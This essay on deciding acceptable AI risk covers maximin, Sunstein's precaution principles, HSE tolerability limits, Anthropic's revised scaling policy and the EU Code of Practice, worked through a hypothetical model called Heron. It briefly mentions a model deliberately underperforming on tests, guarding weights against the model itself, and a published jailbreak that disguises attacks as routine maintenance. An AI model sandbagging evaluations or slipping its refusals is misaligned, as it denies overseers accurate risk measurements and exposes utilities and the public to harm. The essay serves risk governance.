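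*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs a list of possible outcomes but no probabilities, so it seems to suit Knightian uncertainty, in which people can describe the outcomes but cannot say how likely they are. *'We simply do not know'* notes that some people see the risk of an AI catastrophe this way.

In the example, publishing and hosting have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other. The developer would have to cancel, even if the model could save a million lives a year. But cancelling also has a worst outcome, such as a natural epidemic that the model's medicines would have stopped. If that epidemic could kill 101 million people, maximin would rule out cancelling because of a difference that nobody could reliably estimate.

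An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, defends using maximin to regulate AI, but only for technologies with a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm". This restriction excludes Pascal's mugging cases, where the threatened harm is enormous but its probability is negligible. But regulators need at least a rough probability to decide that a risk is nontrivial, so they would still need the kind of estimate that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

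In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which regulators restrict an activity unless its backers show it is safe. Inaction and regulation also create risks, so the strong version, applied consistently, would rule out every option. His *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends a narrower version, under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians delay because the burdens of precautions come now and the benefits much later, and that sometimes nobody can assign probabilities.

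Given the first of these reasons, the principle partly corrects how people apply expected value. Its weakness is that almost anything counts as "possible". Read literally, the principle would require a developer to take precautions against the mugger, or precautions that carry catastrophic risks of their own. Sunstein's defenders can answer that a precaution's benefits must also outweigh its drawbacks, but that is hard to judge when probabilities are unknown.

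*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) advises regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm to buy an "option", meaning to give something up now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. In the example, hosting is such an option because the developer can still publish next year. Hosting for a year leads to about 900 more deaths than publishing if the bottom row is right, and 89,000 fewer if the top row is right. If those are the only two possibilities, hosting is better in that first year when the top row has more than about a 1% chance of being right.

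The option is worth more if the developer uses the year to learn, for example by running laboratory trials with novices or paying skilled people to break the filters.

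## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

A developer that hosts a model for a year to learn more about it exposes people to some risk. How much risk is acceptable depends on values as well as evidence. Two assessors could agree that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and still disagree about whether to release it.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a company might refuse to add more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known virus. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observed that companies seemed to choose these levels by considering whether an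 ability could lead to large-scale harm, but not how likely that harm was.

They recommend working backwards from a risk threshold to a capability threshold. Suppose 20 groups a year would try to use a model for the attack above, and filters stop 19 of them. The company stays within its risk threshold if the remaining attempt has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Experts put the chance at 1 in 50,000 for a model that solves 30% of a laboratory-skills test, and at 1 in 5,000 for one that solves 60%, so the capability threshold belongs between those scores. If the filters failed, all 20 groups would have the model's help, and the risk from even the weaker model would be four times the risk threshold. A capability threshold is therefore valid only with the safeguards the company assumed when choosing it.

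Risk thresholds let a company hold biological and hacking risks to the same standard, because it can measure both in expected deaths. A company that sets a threshold in advance cannot adjust it to suit the results, but it may be tempted to produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, which makes the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

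"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" concludes that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but should not yet base decisions on risk thresholds alone, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests.

That is sensible, but part of the case for relying on capability thresholds has weakened since 2024. Koessler and colleagues expected test results to be much less uncertain than risk estimates. Anthropic (2026) has since reported that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available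 before the studies finished. If a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has to use judgement there too, and it should at least state what level of risk it is trying to stay below.

### How Britain decides what is tolerable

Older industries have had decades to settle such limits. In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which divides risks into three regions. HSE normally rules out "unacceptable" risks whatever the benefits, and regards "broadly acceptable" risks as insignificant. "Tolerable" risks fall between the two. People put up with them for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

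HSE considers a person's risk of dying unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. It considers the risk broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. HSE calls these figures guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the 1949 court judgment behind the ALARP rule. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not.

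Suppose that each year a filter for an AI model costs £30 million and prevents five expected deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered major chemical sites and valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value the benefit is £8.25 million, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the filter. But the guidance also mentions a suggestion that, for risks close to the unacceptable region, costs could reach ten times the benefits before they become grossly disproportionate. The filter costs about 3.6 times its benefit, so a developer whose risk is close to that region would probably have to install it.

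The rule that risks be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would be harder to apply to AI than to a factory. Inspectors usually judge whether an employer has complied by checking that it follows good practice, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has worked out with industry and trade unions. AI has little established good practice. For new technology, HSE expects companies to follow whatever good practice exists, then weigh how much any further measure would reduce the risk against the money, time and effort it would take. A developer might also count falling behind competitors as a reason against a safeguard, and could use that argument to reject almost any safeguard.

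### Limits for accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk does little to prevent global catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, with the deaths spread evenly around the world. Each person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 1 in 8 million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. Even a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would just reach the limit for members of the public.

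Regulators therefore also limit "societal risk". They plot an FN-curve, which shows how often accidents kill N or more people. At one point on HSE's limit, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure goes back to the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the danger just tolerable after improvements.

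To extend the limit to larger accidents, an assessor has to choose how quickly it should fall:

limit for N deaths = 1/5,000 × (50/N)ᵃ

If a is 1, the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths. If a is 2, it falls with their square. For 5,000 deaths, 50/N is 1/100:

a = 1: 1/5,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 500,000 a year
a = 2: 1/5,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 50 million a year

The gap widens for larger catastrophes:

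| Deaths | Limit if a = 1 | Limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

In its now-withdrawn guidance, HSE assumed that a is 1 and noted that research had questioned building in extra aversion to large accidents. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, Dutch officials give extra weight to large death tolls in their criteria for industrial hazards, but weight every death equally in their cost-benefit analyses of flood defences. It seems better for N to include the extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals than to square N, because nobody then has to guess what the square stands for.

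Industries also differ in how much risk they tolerate. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A developer that borrows a limit from another industry can therefore choose one that suits it.

### What the British limit would mean for an AI model

Someone has to define what the limit covers before an assessor can apply it. HSE assesses a "single major industrial activity" as a whole, such as all the chemical units that one company controls on a site. Otherwise a company could divide a dangerous plant into ten parts and declare each part safe. By the same logic, an AI developer should add up the risk from all its models.

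Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the period and area over which it is measured. Koessler and colleagues think a period of 12 months might suit AI companies, but a biological weapon that takes three years to build would fall outside it. They also point out that US nuclear regulators count the population within 50 miles of a power plant, whereas an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere.

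The assessor then needs an estimate of how often the harm would occur. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that AI as good as top virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, bringing it to 1.5%. That increase is 120,000 times the limit of 1 in 10 million. If the experts overestimated it a thousandfold, the true increase would still be 120 times the limit. With the safeguards they considered, they estimated that AI that helped non-experts make influenza would add about 0.1 points, or 10,000 times the limit.

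These figures do not establish that the risk from AI is intolerable, because they cover AI from every developer, while HSE's limit applies to a single activity. Dividing them by ten developers would still leave them above the limit, however. HSE also warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam. But a company that claims to meet the standards of the chemical industry would need evidence that the probabilities are extremely low, which available forecasting methods cannot supply. Alternatively, society could knowingly accept a higher risk from AI because of its benefits.

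### Ten developers with a negligible share each

Part of the 1.5% would exist without AI, and part of the rest would exist without any particular company. Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually cover only marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. The right baseline for a new model is less clear. It could be a world without AI, a world with competitors' current models, or one with the models they are expected to release soon.

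Suppose ten developers together create a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths a year. If each model helps different attackers, each developer adds about 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 expected deaths. Those 1,000 expected deaths are no less serious because other developers add 9,000 more, so a developer would be mistaken to call its share negligible on the grounds that nine-tenths of the danger would remain without it.

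The case is harder if attackers could use any of the ten models equally well. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another, and the risk would stay at 1%. Each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, because it takes the other nine models as given, yet the ten models together still cause 10,000 expected deaths.

A company cannot fairly point to its competitors to excuse abilities that none of them offers yet. The first developer to release such a model created the whole 1% risk. Even if its rivals would have caught up three months later, its early release added three months of danger, or 2,500 expected deaths.

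A marginal risk of zero may be a good reason for a company that releases later not to withdraw alone, but it doesn't justify all ten carrying on. The companies or a regulator would have to assess the total risk and require the same safeguards of everyone, because attackers would use whichever model had the weakest safeguards. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

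### How Anthropic changed its standard

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The commitment had an escape clause, though readers could easily take it as a promise about absolute risk, whatever competitors did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace this clause through the policy's earlier versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

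Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and is now at 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, once AI can automate large amounts of research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use its models or stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious research into security, central records of its AI development and better testing, but does not guarantee the result. It must explain in its regular Risk Reports whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

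Its main reason is a collective-action problem. If one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause would backfire depends on how much safer the careful company is and where its customers would go. Suppose two companies have a billion users each, and the careful company's models cause one unit of harm per billion users while its rival's cause three, for a total of four. If the careful company withdraws and all its users switch to the rival, the total rises to six, but it falls if fewer than a third switch. If the two companies are equally dangerous, a withdrawal cannot raise the total. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on evidence that it is substantially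 safer than its rivals. The example also leaves out the possibility that Anthropic's own releases push its rivals to move faster.

Anthropic also gave the practical reasons that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards its old policy seemed to require might be impossible for one company to implement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy also distorted risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause, so staff felt great pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but this incentive is a weakness of any rule that punishes a company for an honest finding.

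The new policy offers some protection against the ten-developer problem. If Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high and defends its own decision partly on marginal grounds, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the decision relies heavily on the marginal argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If all ten developers did that, the public would at least learn that the total was high.

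### The argument over broken promises

Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, first reacted badly to the new policy and then warmed to it. They say Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which is the option they prefer. They also welcome Risk Reports covering models in internal use.

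But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also still largely evaluates its own work.

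Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of abandoning many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong and whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable.

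Habryka's position is the most convincing. The escape clause means Anthropic never promised to pause unconditionally, but its own summary of the policy did not mention the clause. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. People who relied on the promise when making decisions have a fair complaint even if the new policy is better.

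In a second post, Mowshowitz finds a gap in the new commitments. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong safety argument. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will at least match them. Neither commitment covers the case where a close competitor has weaker safeguards, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would then rely on its own judgement of whether the benefits justify the risk.

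### Who benefits and who decides

That judgement is difficult even for someone with no stake in the outcome. Suppose the virology model, with its 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100 million people, also leads to medicines that save 4,000 lives a year, far more than the average of ten deaths a year expected from the epidemic risk. If the British limit falls in proportion to deaths, it is 1 in 10 billion a year for an epidemic of that size, and the model's risk is a thousand times higher. A regulator that applied the limit strictly would give up nearly 4,000 lives a year, on average, to avoid a very unlikely catastrophe.

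Benefits are also hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used data from aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. An AI developer's revenue would leave out much of the value of a medical discovery, and it would include money that customers had just moved from another company.

The people who benefit may not be the people at risk. HSE's limit is ten times stricter for members of the public than for workers, partly because society imposes the risk on the public. Most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have agreed to the risk, and many would never have used the model. The model's developer earns the revenue but would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, so it should not have the final say on whether the benefits justify the risk, however sincere its staff are.

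Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. There is a precedent in the chemical industry. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, elected representatives in Parliament define the British public's attitude to major hazards, with advice from experts and those affected. Anthropic also thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund reply that if the company believes this, it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

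Mowshowitz sees a danger in letting government decide whether a risk is acceptable, because officials with an open-ended veto over releases could use it to pressure companies for other purposes. Dividing the work would reduce that danger. A legislature could publicly set the tolerable level of risk, and independent specialists could judge whether each developer's evidence meets it. Developers would still supply most of the evidence, but they would no longer choose the standard. They largely can now, even under laws like the EU's that expect them to judge whether their risks are acceptable.

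Ministers could accept the danger at Canvey Island on behalf of the people who lived there, but no national legislature can accept the risk of a global epidemic on behalf of people in other countries, because it represents only its own voters. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. Until they do, a developer in a permissive country can expose people elsewhere to a risk their own governments would have refused.

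## A workable process from planning to withdrawal

The EU has the most detailed official process for managing a model's risks from start to finish. Its July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a Safety and Security chapter for developers whose models pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

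The chapter sets out the steps a developer must take but lets the developer choose nearly all the numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written at SaferAI, offers more help with setting them and borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

A hypothetical model called Heron shows how the two fit together. Heron will be very good at writing software, and its developer worries that someone will use it to attack a power or water company. The developer will accept at most $10 million a year in expected damage from such attacks. It halves that limit to $5 million as a safety margin in case its estimates are wrong. The table gives the developer's estimates, each for the kind of release it was planning at the time.

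| New evidence | Chance of a successful attack each year | Cost if one succeeds (average) | Expected damage a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | 0.4% | $100 million to $1 billion ($300 million) | $1.2 million | Train, and plan a public release with filters |
| Quick test halfway through | 1% | $100 million to $2 billion ($400 million) | $4 million | Continue, with better security |
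| Simulated attacks after training | 1.8% | $50 million to $1 billion ($250 million) | $4.5 million | Begin internal use |
| Outside test of the filters | 4.5% | $50 million to $1.5 billion ($300 million) | $13.5 million | **Cancel the public release** |
| Plan for vetted customers only | 0.45% | $50 million to $1 billion ($200 million) | $0.9 million | Release to them |
| Break-in with a stolen account | 2% | $5 million to $1 billion ($150 million) | $3 million | Keep available, with stricter logins |
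| New way around the refusals | 6% | $5 million to $1.5 billion ($200 million) | $12 million | Withdraw |

### The framework and the limit

Under the Code, a developer starts by writing a framework. In it, the developer describes when it will test its models, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each level of danger requires, and who is responsible. It also forecasts when its models will pass the highest level of danger they have reached so far. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or near miss. With every update, it must note what changed and why.

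The developer must approve its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. It could therefore still be writing the framework while the model trains. Campos and colleagues want most of the work finished before the final training run. By then the developer would have modelled the risks, set its limit, chosen its thresholds and predicted which safeguards it will need. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for new dangers would remain. Their timetable is better because strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure to cut corners grows as release approaches.

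*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* also proposes setting thresholds in pairs. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on the Cybench hacking puzzles must have level 3 security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Once a developer has set its risk limit and the threshold for the key risk indicator, the risk model determines how good the safeguards must be. If the developer cannot make them that good, it has to stop.

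Campos and colleagues concede that nobody can yet establish such links rigorously. But even a rough pair is useful, because it keeps staff from quietly lowering the standard for safeguards after seeing the model's scores.

Heron's developer forecasts a 20% chance that Heron will be able to attack a utility from start to finish. If it can, there is a 10% yearly chance that someone succeeds with it, or 2% if filters stop four out of five attempts. With the filters, the expected damage is:

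0.20 × 0.02 × $300 million = $1.2 million a year

Without the filters it would be $6 million, which is over the $5 million limit. The developer therefore writes down a capability threshold and the safeguard it requires: if Heron completes more than half of a set of simulated attacks, the filters must stop at least 80% of attempts before it can be released publicly.

### Trigger points during training

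The chapter requires lighter tests between full assessments, at "trigger points" that the developer chooses and justifies. The developer can base these points on time, computing power, the stage of development, who has access, or which tools the model can use. Bad results call for a wider assessment.

A full assessment is required before the model goes on the market and again when something important changes. This requirement doesn't cover models that a company never intends to sell, such as the research model in the Hugging Face incident. The lighter tests should still cover such models, but the developer decides whether the results justify anything more.

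Halfway through training, Heron passes a quick test of finding flaws in industrial software. The developer thinks that a model on course to gain the dangerous ability would pass 80% of the time at this stage, and any other model 20% of the time. The chance that Heron will have the ability rises from 20% to:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

The flaws it found are in equipment that many utilities use, so one attack could hit several of them. The developer therefore also raises its estimate of the cost, which brings the expected damage to $4 million. Training continues, but the security team moves the weights to an isolated network months earlier than planned.

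### Identifying and analysing the risks

Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and public health. For each risk, it writes scenarios, gathers evidence from outside the model (such as past incidents and expert interviews), tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Heron's developer would need separate estimates for each risk.

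The chapter allows the estimate to be either a probability distribution or a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high". A developer can therefore comply by using a matrix, which may rank a larger risk below a smaller one.

The rules on testing are stricter. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice the time METR had with Mythos 5.1.

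When Heron finishes training, testers give it a simulated copy of a water company's network, and it completes six of ten attacks. They expected a result this good 90% of the time from a model with the dangerous ability and 10% of the time from one without it, so the chance that Heron has the ability rises from 50% to 90%. That chance would be closer to 50% if the simulation mostly repeated the earlier test instead of measuring something new.

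The simulation also showed that engineers could restore the water supply in days instead of weeks, so the average cost of an attack falls to $250 million. The expected damage from a public release is now $4.5 million, just under the threshold. In the meantime, the developer lets 300 vetted staff use Heron. The developer estimates a 0.4% chance per year of an attack through misuse or theft during internal use, or $1 million in expected damage.

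### The decision and the safeguards

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer defines measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code lets the developer define "acceptable", so the quality of the process depends heavily on how honestly the developer sets that limit.

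Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. The chapter exempts a developer that looked early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Another exemption covers models no more dangerous than an approved "safe reference model". Any model on the market before the Code came out can serve as a reference, even without a full assessment, unless there is reason to think it unsafe. This second exemption matters less over time, because fewer new models are as weak as those of early 2025.

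Heron's outside evaluators find that its filters stop only half of their attempts. The yearly chance of a successful attack rises to 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05). The people who get past the filters tend to be the most skilled and would choose larger targets, so the average cost rises to $300 million. Expected damage is $13.5 million a year, and the developer cancels the public release. The written pair requires the same decision, because Heron crossed the danger threshold and its filters missed their target.

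This decision is fairly robust, since the estimate would have to be 2.7 times too high for a public release to be acceptable. The estimate after the simulation was much more fragile, because an error of about 11% would have put it over the limit. That made the test of the filters well worth running.

The chapter lists safeguards such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, giving access in stages and holding back the weights at first. Developers must also protect the weights against insiders, including the model itself, and against outside criminals, defined as the equivalent of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The chapter sets no such standard for attacks by states, but developers must plan for any other attackers they expect.

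Heron's developer chooses staged access. It offers the model to 200 security firms and utilities whose identities it has checked, and watches their use closely enough to stop many attacks midway. Expected damage falls below $1 million.

### The model report

Before release, the developer sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In it, the developer explains why the risk is acceptable, how it reached its decision and what the tests found, and includes at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation. Random selection is a good idea because a developer that picks its own examples can make a model look better than it is.

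The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. Heron's conditions would include a customer losing control of an account and anyone publishing a reliable way around its refusals. The developer must update the report if one of these happens, before it releases any deliberate change that undermines the argument, and every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

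The AI Office sees the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Incidents and withdrawal

Signatories must report serious incidents within a set number of days of learning that their model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
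| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Four months after release, a thief uses a customer's stolen login to break into a water company with Heron's help. Monitoring catches the attack, which does $5 million in damage. The attack confirms Heron's ability and shows that vetted accounts are easier to steal than the developer had thought, so the developer now puts the yearly chance of a successful attack at 2%. Because the response was quick, it lowers its estimate of the average cost of a successful attack to $150 million. The developer reports the breach within five days and requires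 customers to log in with a physical security key.

Then a researcher publishes a prompt that gets past Heron's refusals and disguises an attack as routine maintenance. Monitoring would now catch most attacks only at a late stage. The estimate rises to 6% a year at an average of $200 million, and the developer withdraws the model. It moves customers to an older one so that utilities that used Heron to find their own weaknesses still have a model to use. The developer's security duties continue until it securely deletes Heron's weights.

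### Who owns the risk and who checks

At several points in Heron's life, someone who wanted the revenue could have argued for going ahead. Campos and colleagues therefore separate the person who manages a risk from the people who oversee and audit that work. The Code divides the work in a similar way:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | In Heron's case |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the risk | Head of research or product | Proposes the public release and answers for the filters |
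| Supporting and monitoring | Chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product | Makes the estimates and orders the outside test |
| Overseeing | A committee of the board | Approves the limit and questions any exception |
| Giving assurance | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Checks that the test used the version meant for release |

The chief risk officer's independence matters most when the estimate is $4.5 million, just within the limit, and the head of product could reasonably call further tests a waste of time. Campos and colleagues also recommend a risk register that lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, its paired indicators and what staff will do next.

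The roles are still unclear enough in practice that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added a detailed checklist in October. The Code also requires companies to give each role enough staff, money, information and computing power. It requires them to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by not retaliating against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities on reasonable grounds.

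### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

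The duties took effect for new models in August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

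The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

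The Hugging Face incident shows how little the reporting rules guarantee. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and announced this the next day. If the Code's five-day deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI could have reported on time even if officials first learned of the breach from its blog.

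### How company frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from the SaferAI framework. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion.

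| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Any company could improve a great deal by copying its competitors. Cohere, which came last, did best at ranking risks by likelihood and severity. Naver, which scored 10% overall, was one of the few to say how often it would test its models.

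No company had a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed, and none scored above 10% on setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as the 80% target for Heron's filters. None defined its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of the plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%.

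Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes, so a low score does not prove that the company is careless. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and had done worst on securing model weights. Under the grading, a company also gets credit for having a threshold, even if that threshold is far too high.

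The ranking also depends on the choice of criteria. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also counts what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI wrote the standard, did the grading and helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The grades are also a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy SaferAI graded. The gaps are more convincing than the ranking, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a numerical limit.

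### What American states require

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Code. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as continued self-regulation. It also covers oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

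Three states have gone further. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, set out the newer duties, which come on top of California's SB 53:

| From | State | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use; send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers |
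| 1 January 2027 | New York | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Start of 2027 | Illinois | Duties similar to those in the other two states |
| 2028 | Illinois | Have an independent audit every year |

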